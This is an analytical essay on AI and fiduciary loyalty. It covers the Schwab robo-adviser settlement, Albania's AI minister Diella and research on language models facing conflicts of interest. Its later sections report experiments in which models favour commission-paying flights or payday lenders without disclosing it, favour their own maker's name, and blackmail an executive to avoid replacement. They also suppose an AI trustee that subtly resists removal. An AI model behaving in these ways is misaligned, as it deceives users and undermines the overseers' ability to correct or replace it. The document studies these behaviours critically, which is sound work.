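Schwab's advertisements promised "no advisory fees" and "no hidden fees", as ThinkAdvisor (2022) reported. Its disclosures said that a disciplined method of building portfolios determined the amount of cash. But Gurbir Grewal, then director of enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, said that Schwab had set the amount according to how much money it wanted to make. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's internal analyses had shown that the cash would make the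 portfolios less profitable for clients under most market conditions. The SEC added that clients would earn less while taking the same risk, so Schwab could not defend the cash simply as a safer choice.

In June 2022, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients to settle SEC charges over statements they had made between March 2015 and November 2018. They did not admit or deny the findings. The sum was $52 million in surrendered profits and interest plus a $135 million penalty. It came from the companies that had profited from the robo-adviser, which had no money of its own.

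The SEC's charge concerned what Schwab had failed to disclose, not the cash allocation itself. Some clients had challenged the allocation in a class action, alleging that Schwab had breached its fiduciary duty by putting too much of their money in cash. A federal judge in California dismissed that case on 7 June 2022, six days before the SEC announced the settlement. Schwab could also reasonably defend the arrangement, because it charged no advisory fee and clients paid for the service through the bank's margin instead. Many people might accept that bargain, but they needed to know what the cash would cost them to compare it with a competitor's fee.

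Under Langbein's best-interest test, Schwab would have had to prove that the amount of cash was prudent and good for its clients, and its own analyses would have been the best evidence against it. Under the sole-interest rule, clients would not have needed those analyses. Langbein is right that modern firms keep records that a court can use, but Schwab's records were inside the firm while its misleading statements continued for more than three and a half years, and a regulator with investigative powers brought the findings to light.

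The case also bears on Resnick's argument that people can audit and correct an AI system in a way they cannot correct a director's friendships. Schwab's analysts found the problem, but the people who could have reduced the cash worked for a company that earned money from it.

### How a setting can serve the owner

A simplified model shows how this can happen without any dishonest code. It is not the formula that Schwab used. Suppose that a program chooses each client's portfolio by solving this problem:

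maximise E(R) − (γ/2) × Var(R), subject to c ≥ f

R is the portfolio's return over a year. E(R) is the return the client can expect, and Var(R), the variance, measures how far the actual return is likely to stray from E(R). The number γ (gamma) represents how much the client dislikes risk, which the program estimates from the client's answers to a questionnaire. The program therefore looks for the highest expected return after a deduction for risk. The share of the account in cash is c, and the owner chooses f, the smallest share that the program may hold in cash.

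The formula does not include the owner's profit. The owner's bank earns A × c × s, where A is the amount in the account and s is the bank's margin on the cash. The program never calculates these earnings. But if it would otherwise choose less cash than the minimum f, raising f increases both c and the bank's income.

A hypothetical client has $100,000 and must keep at least 10% of it in cash. The bank holds that $10,000 and, at a margin of 2%, earns $200 a year on it. If the client's other investments are expected to return 5.5 percentage points more than cash, holding the cash costs the client an expected $550 a year. The client loses more than the bank gains because the bank does not receive the return the client gives up.

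The owner may not be responsible for the whole $550. Part of the higher return compensates for risk, and a cautious client would want some cash anyway. If the program would have held 4% in cash without the minimum, the owner's setting accounts for only the remaining $6,000, which costs the client $330 in expected return and earns the bank an extra $120. If the program would have held 12%, the minimum has no effect.

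But the owner sets the minimum once for all clients. With 100,000 clients like the one who loses $550, the bank earns $20 million a year and the clients give up $55 million. Human advisers would have to persuade each client separately to get the same result, and some advisers might refuse.

This program has no wealth, family or career, so all the premises of the argument from selflessness hold for it. It still serves an interest that competes with the client's, because its owner has written that interest into the problem it solves. In *Mothew*'s terms, the benefit goes to "a third person". The conflict belongs to the company that chooses f, and the program's decisions harm the client. This refutes the claim that a selfless system cannot have a conflict of interest, unless the claim's supporters define the term so narrowly that it excludes this harm.

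Resnick's kind of audit would have to change to detect this. An auditor who gave the program two identical clients with different names would get identical portfolios, because the program treats both clients equally badly. The auditor would instead have to rerun the program with f at zero, compare the results, and find out who chose f and why. A small minimum can have an innocent purpose, such as covering withdrawals without forced sales. Owners can also influence decisions through the list of funds a program may buy or, with a language model, through instructions that clients never see.

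### The SEC's attempt to regulate the conflict itself

A year after the Schwab settlement, the SEC proposed rules that could have applied to the cash minimum itself. *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) covered algorithms, models and similar methods that investment advisers and brokers use to predict, guide or direct investors' behaviour. A firm would have had to check any such technology it used with investors for conflicts, and if a conflict led it to put its own interest ahead of theirs, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

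The commissioners who supported the proposal worried that even an honest firm could unintentionally build its own interests into a system, and that its staff might not notice because the software was opaque. They also argued that technology can quickly spread a conflict to many investors. The conflicts were familiar. A broker who earns a commission on each trade gains when clients trade too often. An adviser whose fee is a percentage of the account has a reason to encourage clients to move their retirement savings into it. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, argued in its *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* that firms must not put their interests ahead of investors', whatever technology they use.

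Under the SEC's proposal, the owner of the invented robo-adviser would have had to identify the minimum cash share as a possible conflict and ask whether it put the bank's income ahead of the client's return. If it did, the owner could have removed the minimum or cancelled its effect, perhaps by paying clients the return they had lost. Telling clients about it would not have been enough. The proposal would also have required firms to write down how they evaluated their technology and decided what to do about conflicts.

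Under the SEC's definition, a conflict existed whenever a technology "takes into consideration" an interest of the firm. An owner could have argued that the number 10% was not an interest and that the program had no information about the bank. The SEC would probably have rejected that argument, given its concern about unintentional conflicts, but a court might have had to decide.

SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2023) dissented in *Through the Looking Glass*, objecting that the definition of covered technology was broad enough to include spreadsheets and mathematical formulas. The SEC's own explanation supported her with the example of a spreadsheet that recommends how to divide money between types of investment. She also thought a firm would struggle to know when it had tested enough to find one conflicted factor among thousands. The SEC estimated that a firm with complex technology would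 need 350 hours to comply at first and 175 hours a year after that. Peirce doubted the figures and expected small firms to give up useful technology.

Her argument about disclosure matters more to trustees. American securities law relies heavily on telling investors about conflicts and letting them decide. Peirce accused her colleagues of treating investors as unable to think for themselves. Supporters of the proposal replied that a single disclosure at the start might be too long or too vague, especially if the software kept changing its behaviour in response to the investor. Peirce's argument is stronger for a simple cash minimum. A firm could state the typical yearly cost in dollars beside the promise of no advisory fee, and many clients would understand it. Disclosure works less well when a system adjusts many settings for each client. It also does little for the nine-year-old beneficiary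 of a trust, who cannot give informed consent or move her money elsewhere.

Peirce also argued that existing duties were sufficient. Advisers already owed fiduciary duties, and brokers already had to follow Regulation Best Interest when they made recommendations to ordinary investors. The Schwab case partly supports her, because the SEC obtained $187 million without a special rule for software. But that case was based on misleading statements, so it doesn't show what the SEC could have done if Schwab had fully explained its minimum.

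Industry groups raised a different objection. InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC rule on data analytics praised by consumer groups, ripped by industry* describes a letter in which several of them warned that the proposal would speed up a move from brokerage to advisory services, although almost all small investors got their advice through brokers. The Insured Retirement Institute, which represents sellers of retirement products, urged the SEC to withdraw the proposal because of its broad compliance burdens, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. These groups speak for firms that would have borne the cost, but the cost would still have been real. A narrower rule covering only settings that raise the income of the firm or its affiliates would have addressed much of the criticism and still covered the cash minimum.

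The SEC withdrew the proposal and 13 others as of 17 June 2025, under a new administration. The agency said in its notice of withdrawal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), that it did not intend to issue final rules and that any future action would start with a new proposal. The withdrawal left the existing duties of advisers and brokers in place.

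American trustees have further duties when they delegate investment decisions. Palkowski, in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, argues that the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, which most states have adopted in some form, may allow a trustee to delegate investment to an AI system. The Act does not define "agent", and he finds no statute that expressly excludes AI. The trustee would have to choose the system carefully, set limits on what it may do and review its performance. Palkowski says a trustee should check, among other things, whether a system is susceptible to conflicts of interest before choosing it, and should check updates to it later. A trustee who followed this advice would ask a robo-adviser's owner how it had set the minimum cash share, and would ask again after each update.

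His reading is plausible but untested. Its weakness is that the Act also requires the agent to use reasonable care, and an AI system cannot owe that duty under current law. Palkowski cites a Pennsylvania decision that a trustee who selects and supervises an agent properly is not responsible for the agent's investment decisions. If the AI system were the agent, a beneficiary could lose money and have no claim against either the careful trustee or the system. Treating the company that supplies the system as the agent would avoid this gap, but that company is also the most likely to profit from the system's settings.

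### Would a non-profit or public owner solve the problem?

If the problem comes from owners who want profit, a charity or public body could run the robo-adviser instead. It would have no shareholders, and if it also had no bank, it could not earn a margin on clients' cash. That would remove the conflict in the Schwab case and make the service a better choice than an otherwise similar one that had the conflict.

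But a non-profit still needs income. Langbein observes that a trustee paid a percentage of the trust's assets may hesitate to distribute money to beneficiaries, because each distribution reduces the fee. It may also resist a beneficiary's attempt to replace it or to end the trust. Neither incentive depends on having shareholders, since a charity can want the fees to pay salaries, support its other work or avoid closing.

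Suppose a charity charges 0.25% of a trust's assets a year for its AI trustee, which must decide whether to spend £20,000 of the daughter's money on her schooling. The payment would reduce the charity's income by £50 a year, too little to justify denying a child an education. But if the charity managed 10,000 similar trusts, a setting that made the AI slightly less likely to approve such payments could protect £500,000 of yearly income. The charity's managers might call the setting prudent and sincerely believe it.

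A publicly owned provider could charge nothing and still have interests of its own. A government that needs to borrow could require its AI trustee to keep at least 20% of every trust in government bonds. The formula would be the same as before, with c as the share in bonds and f at 20%. The government would borrow more cheaply, and beneficiaries would be worse off if other investments suited them better. A trustee may not use a child's money to help the country unless the trust or the law allows it, even if the rule is good for the country, as ministers might argue.

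Removing the owner's financial interest completely would also have drawbacks. Langbein argues that paying trustees made professional skill available to people who would otherwise depend on a willing relative. A provider that earned nothing from trusts would need outside funding, and the funder could influence the settings. A fixed fee that did not depend on cash balances, distributions or the choice of funds would remove more of the incentive than a change in legal form, and it would work for a commercial owner as well as a charity.

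## Albania's AI minister

The officials who run a publicly owned AI system have money, families and careers of their own, even though the system has no shareholders. Albania's government has promoted Diella, an AI system, as a way to stop corruption in public contracts. Prosecutors are now investigating the leaders of the state agency that built and runs it, on suspicion of rigging public contracts.

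Diella, whose name is the Albanian word for sun, began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents and services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which manages the state's digital infrastructure, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the government's own description, which appears in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, Diella had 972,000 interactions by that September.

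### From web assistant to minister

On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Reuters (2025) reported that Diella would "manage and award" all public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts. Rama promised that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". He had a strong reason to do so, because Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030 and the EU regards corruption as one of the main obstacles.

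Rama argued that Diella "has no personal interests, she has no cousins" (Arab News, *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister*, 2025). A week later, the government played a recorded speech by Diella's avatar in parliament. "I have no personal ambitions or interests," the avatar said, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*, a report by the news agency EFE in El País (Uruguay). Fortune (2025) also quotes the avatar as saying that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". The recording shows what the government wanted to claim about Diella, but it isn't evidence of how the system would behave.

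Like a trustee, an official who awards a contract has discretion over other people's money and may not use that discretion to favour a relative. Rama's case for Diella therefore applies the argument from selflessness to public office. Diella is not itself a trustee, because it holds no property for a beneficiary, and trust law does not govern how Albania awards contracts.

### The investigation of AKSHI

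In December 2025, Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime (SPAK) announced that AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were under house arrest. SPAK suspects them of helping to rig the agency's tenders. According to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*, officials allegedly favoured certain companies by setting unlawful criteria for the contracts. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), reports that prosecutors also allege kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

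The case also involves an alleged kidnapping. Men in a car with a police siren seized the technology entrepreneur Gerond Meçe in August 2025, according to 24 Ore's *"Diella", ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*, a longer account of the OCCRP's findings. He said they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. He agreed, and they released him. SPAK accuses two businessmen of unlawfully depriving people of their liberty, but has not accused Karçanaj or Delibashi of this.

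Reports disagree about when prosecutors charged the two officials. Nicole Anliker, in a Swiss newspaper, dates serious criminal charges to December 2025. According to a summary by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, the New York Times reported in January 2026 that prosecutors had not yet formally charged either woman. By late March, Radio Nacional's *E akuzuar si pjesë e grupit kriminal në AKSHI, Mirlinda Karcanaj del* called both women defendants and listed the offences. In August, IntelliNews wrote that prosecutors had charged them but had not indicted anyone. Journalists are probably using "charged" for different steps, since Albanian prosecutors can name someone as a defendant during an investigation, before they ask a court to hold a trial.

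The allegations remain unproven. The OCCRP stressed in August that no court had convicted any of the suspects, and in November Albeu was still reporting only accusations. By then Karçanaj had left the agency and had to report regularly to prosecutors. In an interview described in Java News' *"SPAK e shikoja me admirim", Karçanaj për akuzat ndaj saj*, she argued that a director is responsible for running an institution properly but does not become a criminal because someone else in it breaks the law.

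Even convictions would not show that Diella had steered a contract. In September 2026, EFE reported no sign that anyone had used Diella's platform for wrongdoing, and the OCCRP found that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. That month the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) concluded that Diella's role in procurement was still unclear. Reida Kashta, who heads Albania's Public Procurement Agency, told BIRN that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished its technical specifications.

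Diella may therefore have made no tender decisions that anyone could corrupt, so there is also little basis for crediting it with cleaner procurement. The New York Times cited experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations who said in December 2025 that the AI minister had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. Their claim is hard to reconcile with Kashta's account nine months later.

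### Who answers for its decisions

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike out parts of two presidential decrees from September 2025. The decrees appointed Rama and his cabinet and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The members argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry without a basis in the constitution.

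The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. The court did not decide whether the constitution allows an AI minister, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026). It held that it could not review the disputed passages as it would legislation, because they were addressed to Rama alone and set no general rules. It also held that the members had no standing to bring a dispute about other institutions' powers.

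The court described Diella as an AI platform that has no legal personality, is not a member of the cabinet and cannot act independently. It added that the rules on eligibility for office and on incompatibility do not apply to Diella, according to the news report *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Incompatibility rules help prevent conflicts of interest by barring office-holders from certain other positions. The court exempted Diella because it holds no office, so the exemption does not imply that an AI system cannot have a conflict of interest or serve the wrong person.

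The court said responsibility always remains with the official or body that holds the power by law. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the judges said technology cannot be an excuse for avoiding that responsibility. They also called for human oversight and for a way to suspend an AI system if someone may have tampered with its data. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented because they thought only a human being, who can bear political and legal responsibility, can do a minister's job. They rejected the claim that calling Diella a minister was only a matter of image.

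An official who signs a contract on Diella's recommendation therefore cannot blame Diella. If someone at AKSHI had rigged the recommendation, the official might have had no way of knowing, but would still be answerable for the award under the court's principle. That principle does not settle what AKSHI's staff would owe the losing bidder, or how far Rama's responsibility for running the system extends to a particular contract.

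### The government's defence

Rama has a reasonable answer to the fear that a machine will govern Albania. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports him saying that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, only work that Diella does better than people, such as processing data quickly. The government also says that people will be able to audit the whole process. This plan is more modest than letting Diella award all tenders. It keeps a person accountable, but that person may have relatives to favour when making the final decision.

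The investigation can also count in the government's favour, because it shows that prosecutors can pursue the heads of a powerful state agency. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told the New York Times that the government had not tried to interfere. Rama said only that "we have to wait and see". In a separate case, however, he refused to let parliament lift the immunity of his deputy, Belinda Balluku, El País reported in February 2026. SPAK accuses her of violating equal treatment in tenders, which she denies.

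Rama's point about cousins also has some force. In a country of 2.3 million people, which he calls "a country of cousins", an official who awards contracts is likely to know some of the bidders. A single system that assessed every bid by the same published criteria could prevent many small favours that would otherwise go unnoticed. But anyone who controlled the system could influence every tender at once. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, warned in El País that AI could become a black box that centralises power. AKSHI reports directly to the prime minister, according to Anliker. A procurement official owes loyalty to the public, not to the prime minister, but Rama joked at a conference in Berlin in October 2025 that Diella "is my daughter and she is very loyal to her father" (Tirana Times, *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use*, 2026).

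### What an audit trail would catch

The government's promise of audits matters most if someone inside the state tries to misuse the system. The OCCRP found no clear public explanation of how Diella would receive and evaluate information, so an invented system has to stand in for it. Suppose that an agency wants new software, two companies bid, and the system gives each of them a score:

score = w × P + (1 − w) × Q

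P is a price score, which is 100 for the lowest bid and falls in proportion as bids rise. Q is a quality score out of 100, which the system calculates from the company's documents. The number w is the weight officials give to price.

| | Bid | P | Q | Score if w = 0.6 | Score if w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | €1.0 million | 100 | 70 | 88.0 | 82.0 |
| Company B | €1.3 million | 76.9 | 90 | 82.2 | 84.8 |

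Company A wins if price counts for 60% of the score, and Company B wins if it counts for 40%. An official who has taken a bribe from Company B can set the weight at 40% before the tender opens. The public will then pay €300,000 more, even though the system applies the criteria correctly. An audit trail would record the weight and who chose it, but 40% may be a sensible weight for complicated software. To find the corruption, an auditor would have to compare the weight with those in similar tenders and check whether unusual weights repeatedly favour the same company. SPAK's allegation about unlawful criteria concerns this stage of a tender, before any AI system evaluates a bid.

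The official could instead tamper with the data. Suppose that Company B abandoned an earlier contract, and that including the record of this would lower its quality score from 90 to 60. Its total would then be 66.8 even with the lower weight on price, and Company A would win. To prevent this, the official only has to leave the record out. An audit trail would not show the omission, because it can list only the documents that the system read. An auditor would have to check the file against records held elsewhere, such as those of the courts or the agency that cancelled the contract. Erjon Curraj, a specialist in digital government, told the OCCRP that the main question was who controls the data and who guarantees its integrity.

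Updates are easier to check if someone keeps the old versions. If a programmer at AKSHI changed how the system scored quality, an auditor could run last year's tenders through both versions and see which winners changed. The comparison would identify the contracts that needed a closer look, but it would not prove a corrupt motive, because a routine change by Microsoft or OpenAI could also alter the results.

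An audit trail is most useful when an official overrides the system's recommendation. It would show that the system recommended Company A, that the contract went to Company B, and who signed the award. But it would not catch an official who had already shaped the criteria or the data, and who could then accept the recommendation and attribute the decision to the system.

This assumes that the audit trail is complete and accurate. AKSHI's staff could alter or delete entries if the agency kept the only copy, much as Schwab kept unfavourable analyses inside the firm. A separate body, such as a national audit office, would need its own copy from the start and the right to rerun the system.

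Even a perfect audit trail would not have recorded what Meçe says happened to him. It would have shown only that a company withdrew its complaints, which companies sometimes do for ordinary reasons. Diella cannot be physically threatened, but people at the companies that bid for contracts and challenge the results still can be. An auditor might notice that one company had dropped more than a dozen complaints against the same agency, but a police officer or prosecutor would have to find out why.

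## Tests of language models under conflicts of interest

Diella has apparently not yet scored a real tender, so its record cannot show how a language model behaves when someone else's interest competes with the one it should serve. Researchers have tested other models, with some experiments on the deployer's interests and others on the model's own tendencies.

Asking whether a model has self-interest requires a definition of "interest" that does not depend on wealth, family or feelings. A functional interest is a stable tendency to steer outcomes towards something other than the beneficiary's good. The system need not be conscious or want anything. Suppose a system values shops for trusts, and its valuations are wrong by up to 5% in either direction, at random. It makes mistakes but has no functional interest. It would have one if its valuations were 5% too low whenever its provider was the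 buyer. To count as stable, the tendency must persist when a tester rewords the request or changes the order of the options.

In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Noam Kolt (2025) finds "only limited (though growing) evidence" that AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, pursue self-interest. Still, he thinks legal scholars' earlier dismissals of the possibility are out of date, and he quotes a remark from 2000 that computers, unlike people, "do not embezzle". He also argues that agents often fail their users anyway, which does not surprise him because for-profit companies build the most advanced ones.

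### How a hidden instruction works

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe an "agentic loyalty problem". In their example, a user asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds one seller offering it for $425 and another for $450, and pays $450 because the company that deployed the agent has a deal with the second seller. The user gets the right item within budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

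The deployer can tell a model to favor certain sellers by writing this in the system prompt, without changing the model itself. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the software adds to the user's message and that the user normally does not see. Providers train models to give it priority if it conflicts with the user's message. OpenAI's published specification of February 2025, for example, set out a "chain of command" in which instructions from the platform and the developer rank above the user's.

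The same instruction can be proper or disloyal depending on whom the assistant works for. Riedl and Desai cite an example from OpenAI's specification in which an assistant that represents a seller declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers to describe the seller's own. Most people would expect this from a salesperson. If the assistant were shopping on the customer's behalf, the same reply would be a breach of loyalty.

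A trust beneficiary is in a weaker position than the shopper. If a bank used a language model to manage the daughter's £200,000, the bank would write the system prompt and a bank employee would probably type the requests. The daughter would be neither developer nor user, so her wishes would have no rank in the chain of command. Her interests would count only as far as someone else's instructions or the model's training required.

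In another version of Riedl and Desai's shopping example, nobody has a deal with the seller. The agent chooses the more expensive of two identical phonographs because the seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, which fits the values the agent learned in training. The buyer still pays extra for a purpose that is not their own, so the agent has a functional interest, though one most people would approve of.

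### Sponsored flights

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested whether models follow such instructions at the user's expense. They gave 23 models the role of assistant on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged but did not require the model to favour airlines that paid the site a commission. When a user asked for a flight, the model had two to choose from, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much as the other. Wu and colleagues picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial so that a model's bias towards a particular airline could not explain the result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

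Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Wu and colleagues recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored flight anyway and whether it disclosed the sponsorship when it did. The table gives rates for five of the newer models, averaged over types of user and reasoning settings.

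| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship of a flight it brought up |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

The models rank in nearly opposite order in the two columns. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight least often and hardly ever praised it above the one the user had asked for, but it almost never mentioned the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast promoted sponsored flights the most and disclosed the sponsorship most often. A beneficiary would want both a good recommendation and disclosure, but a provider could truthfully advertise whichever figure looked better.

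In tests by Wu and colleagues, the models favoured the sponsor through what they recommended, emphasised and left out. The researchers detected no false statements about a flight's price, length or stops, so someone checking an AI trustee's letters for lies would miss this kind of disloyalty.

The experimenters also asked what made a model more likely to recommend the sponsored flight. They fitted this formula to the models' choices:

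P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (c₁ − c₂)/w + γ × r × c₂)

Here c₁ is the price of the ordinary flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The number α is the model's starting tendency to recommend the sponsor. A large β means the model responds strongly to the extra cost as a share of the user's wealth, and a large γ means it responds strongly to the commission. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but their response to the commission was less consistent.

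In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this part of the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, and found the same pattern. At a 1% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of users with $500 and 93% of users with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points.

The model seems to have followed the site's suggestion unless the user plainly could not afford it, whereas a salesman who wanted the commission would have paid more attention to the commission's size. This is some evidence that the model was not pursuing the company's profit, but it is not reassuring for trusts. A large trust can afford the more expensive fund or builder, and the duty of loyalty does not allow a trustee to overcharge beneficiaries because they are rich.

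### How far to trust the rates

Maier and colleagues also ran the flight test on ten models that anyone can download, including two that Qwen released in February and April 2026. These models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, from 17% for Phi-4-mini-instruct to 81% for one of the Qwen models. The general finding therefore does not depend on the models that Wu and colleagues chose.

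The exact rates are less certain, because both teams used a language model to classify many of the answers. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 answers to three classifiers, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the classifier. The rate of hidden sponsorship varied even more, from 5% to 34%. A ten-point difference between two models in the table's right-hand column may therefore mean little, but the gap between Grok and Claude is probably too large to result from classification errors alone.

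The most alarming results came when both teams told models to promote payday lenders, which offer short loans at very high interest, and then had a user describe money troubles. GPT-5.1 recommended the loans in 71% of trials in the original experiment. In the replication, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o recommended them in all 200 trials, and the ten downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted any answer that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against these loans would also have counted as promotion. They read 30 answers and concluded that this inflated the total by less than 2%, but 30 answers are too few to establish that.

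Instructions can also reduce the problem. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest, its rate fell from 45% to 26%. But the original experimenters found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to put the user first. Deployers cannot assume that an instruction to be loyal will work, and have to test it on the model they plan to use.

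Users did better by giving their own instructions. Maier and colleagues added a sentence to the user's message asking for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the downloadable models and from 53% to zero on the two OpenAI models. But the added sentence also told the model how to choose, which left little room for favouritism. A trustee choosing a tenant or a school cannot just pick the cheapest acceptable option, and when the beneficiary is nine years old, someone else will be writing the request.

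None of these models was instructed to act as the traveller's fiduciary. They were working for a booking site, whose human staff might also have recommended the sponsors. The experiments therefore do not settle whether a designer could make a model loyal to the traveller, but they show that having no money or career does not make it loyal by default.

Parties other than the deployer can also influence a model. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports tests of six leading models that operated websites on a user's behalf. The models were highly susceptible to nudges, which are page features designed to influence a choice, such as a preselected option. More reasoning changed which nudges worked best but did not make the models immune. A fund company could therefore use the design of its website to influence an AI trustee without the knowledge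 of the bank that deployed the trustee.

### What providers promise about advertising

Companies have begun to sell advertising around AI answers. According to Maier and colleagues, Google extended ads in May 2025 to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Anthropic, however, announced in February 2026 that it would keep its assistant Claude free of advertising.

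According to the marketing blog Goodie, OpenAI's head of advertising, David Dugan, described the company's principles as "answer independence, privacy, and user control". Sponsored material appears below the answer, not inside it. If OpenAI keeps to this separation, it does not give ChatGPT the kind of instruction that Wu and colleagues tested, so their rates do not describe ChatGPT's advertisements. Anthropic's policy of selling no advertisements goes further, because it leaves the company with no advertisers to please, although the company still has its own products to sell.

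Users cannot tell whether a model's answers are independent just by reading them, since a biased recommendation can look the same as an honest one. To check this, someone outside the company would need to compare the model's answers with and without a paying advertiser. A provider's promise about its own app also does not bind a bank or travel site that builds an assistant on the same model and writes its own system prompt.

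Other designs would openly build the advertiser's interest into the answer. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shopping mall assistant that recommends restaurants, which pay to influence its answers. The platform chooses how strongly to promote each restaurant to maximise the sum of the advertisers' value and the user's satisfaction. Very pushy answers score lower on this total because they annoy the user.

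Maximising the combined value to users and advertisers may be reasonable for some businesses, but a trustee could not do it. Suppose one recommendation is worth 10 to the user and nothing to an advertiser, while another is worth 8 to the user and 5 to the advertiser. The platform's objective favours the second, which has a total of 13. The duty of loyalty requires the first, because the advertiser's 5 does not count without the user's informed consent. The conflict is built into the system's objective, as it was built into Schwab's robo-adviser through the cash minimum.

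### Models that faced replacement

The best-known test of a model's own interests is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and that he was having an affair. In the main version, the replacement would also have different goals from those the researchers had given the model.

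Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nobody had told them to protect themselves or to use blackmail.

Anthropic's researchers cautioned that they had built the situation to leave the models few alternatives. They had also placed the affair and the planned replacement close together among a small number of emails, which may have made blackmail seem like the natural next step. They knew of no case in which a deployed model had behaved this way. Providers have released several generations of models since then, so the rates are not reliable estimates for current models.

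In a further test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in about 7% of those in which it stated that it was a test. This counts against the view that the model was playing along with an obvious fiction. But the comparison groups runs by the model's own statements, and whatever led it to call a situation real may also have made blackmail more likely.

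The experiment matters to trusts because removal works even against a trustee with no money, but only if the trustee leaves when a court orders it to. If an AI trustee had even a slight tendency to keep its position, it could act on it without blackmailing anyone, by overstating the cost of changing trustees a little in its reports. The beneficiary would struggle to tell this from honest advice.

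### Favouring one's own name

Models may also favour the company that made them. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 to match model names with pleasant and unpleasant words. On the public websites, each model matched the pleasant words with its own name and the unpleasant ones with a rival's in 87% to 98% of cases.

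The preference disappeared when the researchers tried GPT-4o through the programming interface that businesses use, probably because the website's system prompt identifies the model as ChatGPT and the programming interface does not. When the researchers added a line identifying the model correctly, the preference returned. When they told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it matched Gemini with the pleasant words almost every time. The same thing happened with "Kingo", a model they had invented.

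Lehr and colleagues then asked the models for more practical advice. The models rated job candidates who had praised one AI system or another, security software that ran on one of them, and medical chatbots. In 20 of 24 comparisons, they rated the option that matched their assigned identity significantly better. The differences were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. By the researchers' calculation, these differences gave the matching option about a 66% chance of being rated higher, compared with 50% from an unbiased judge. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased reduced the figure only to about 65%.

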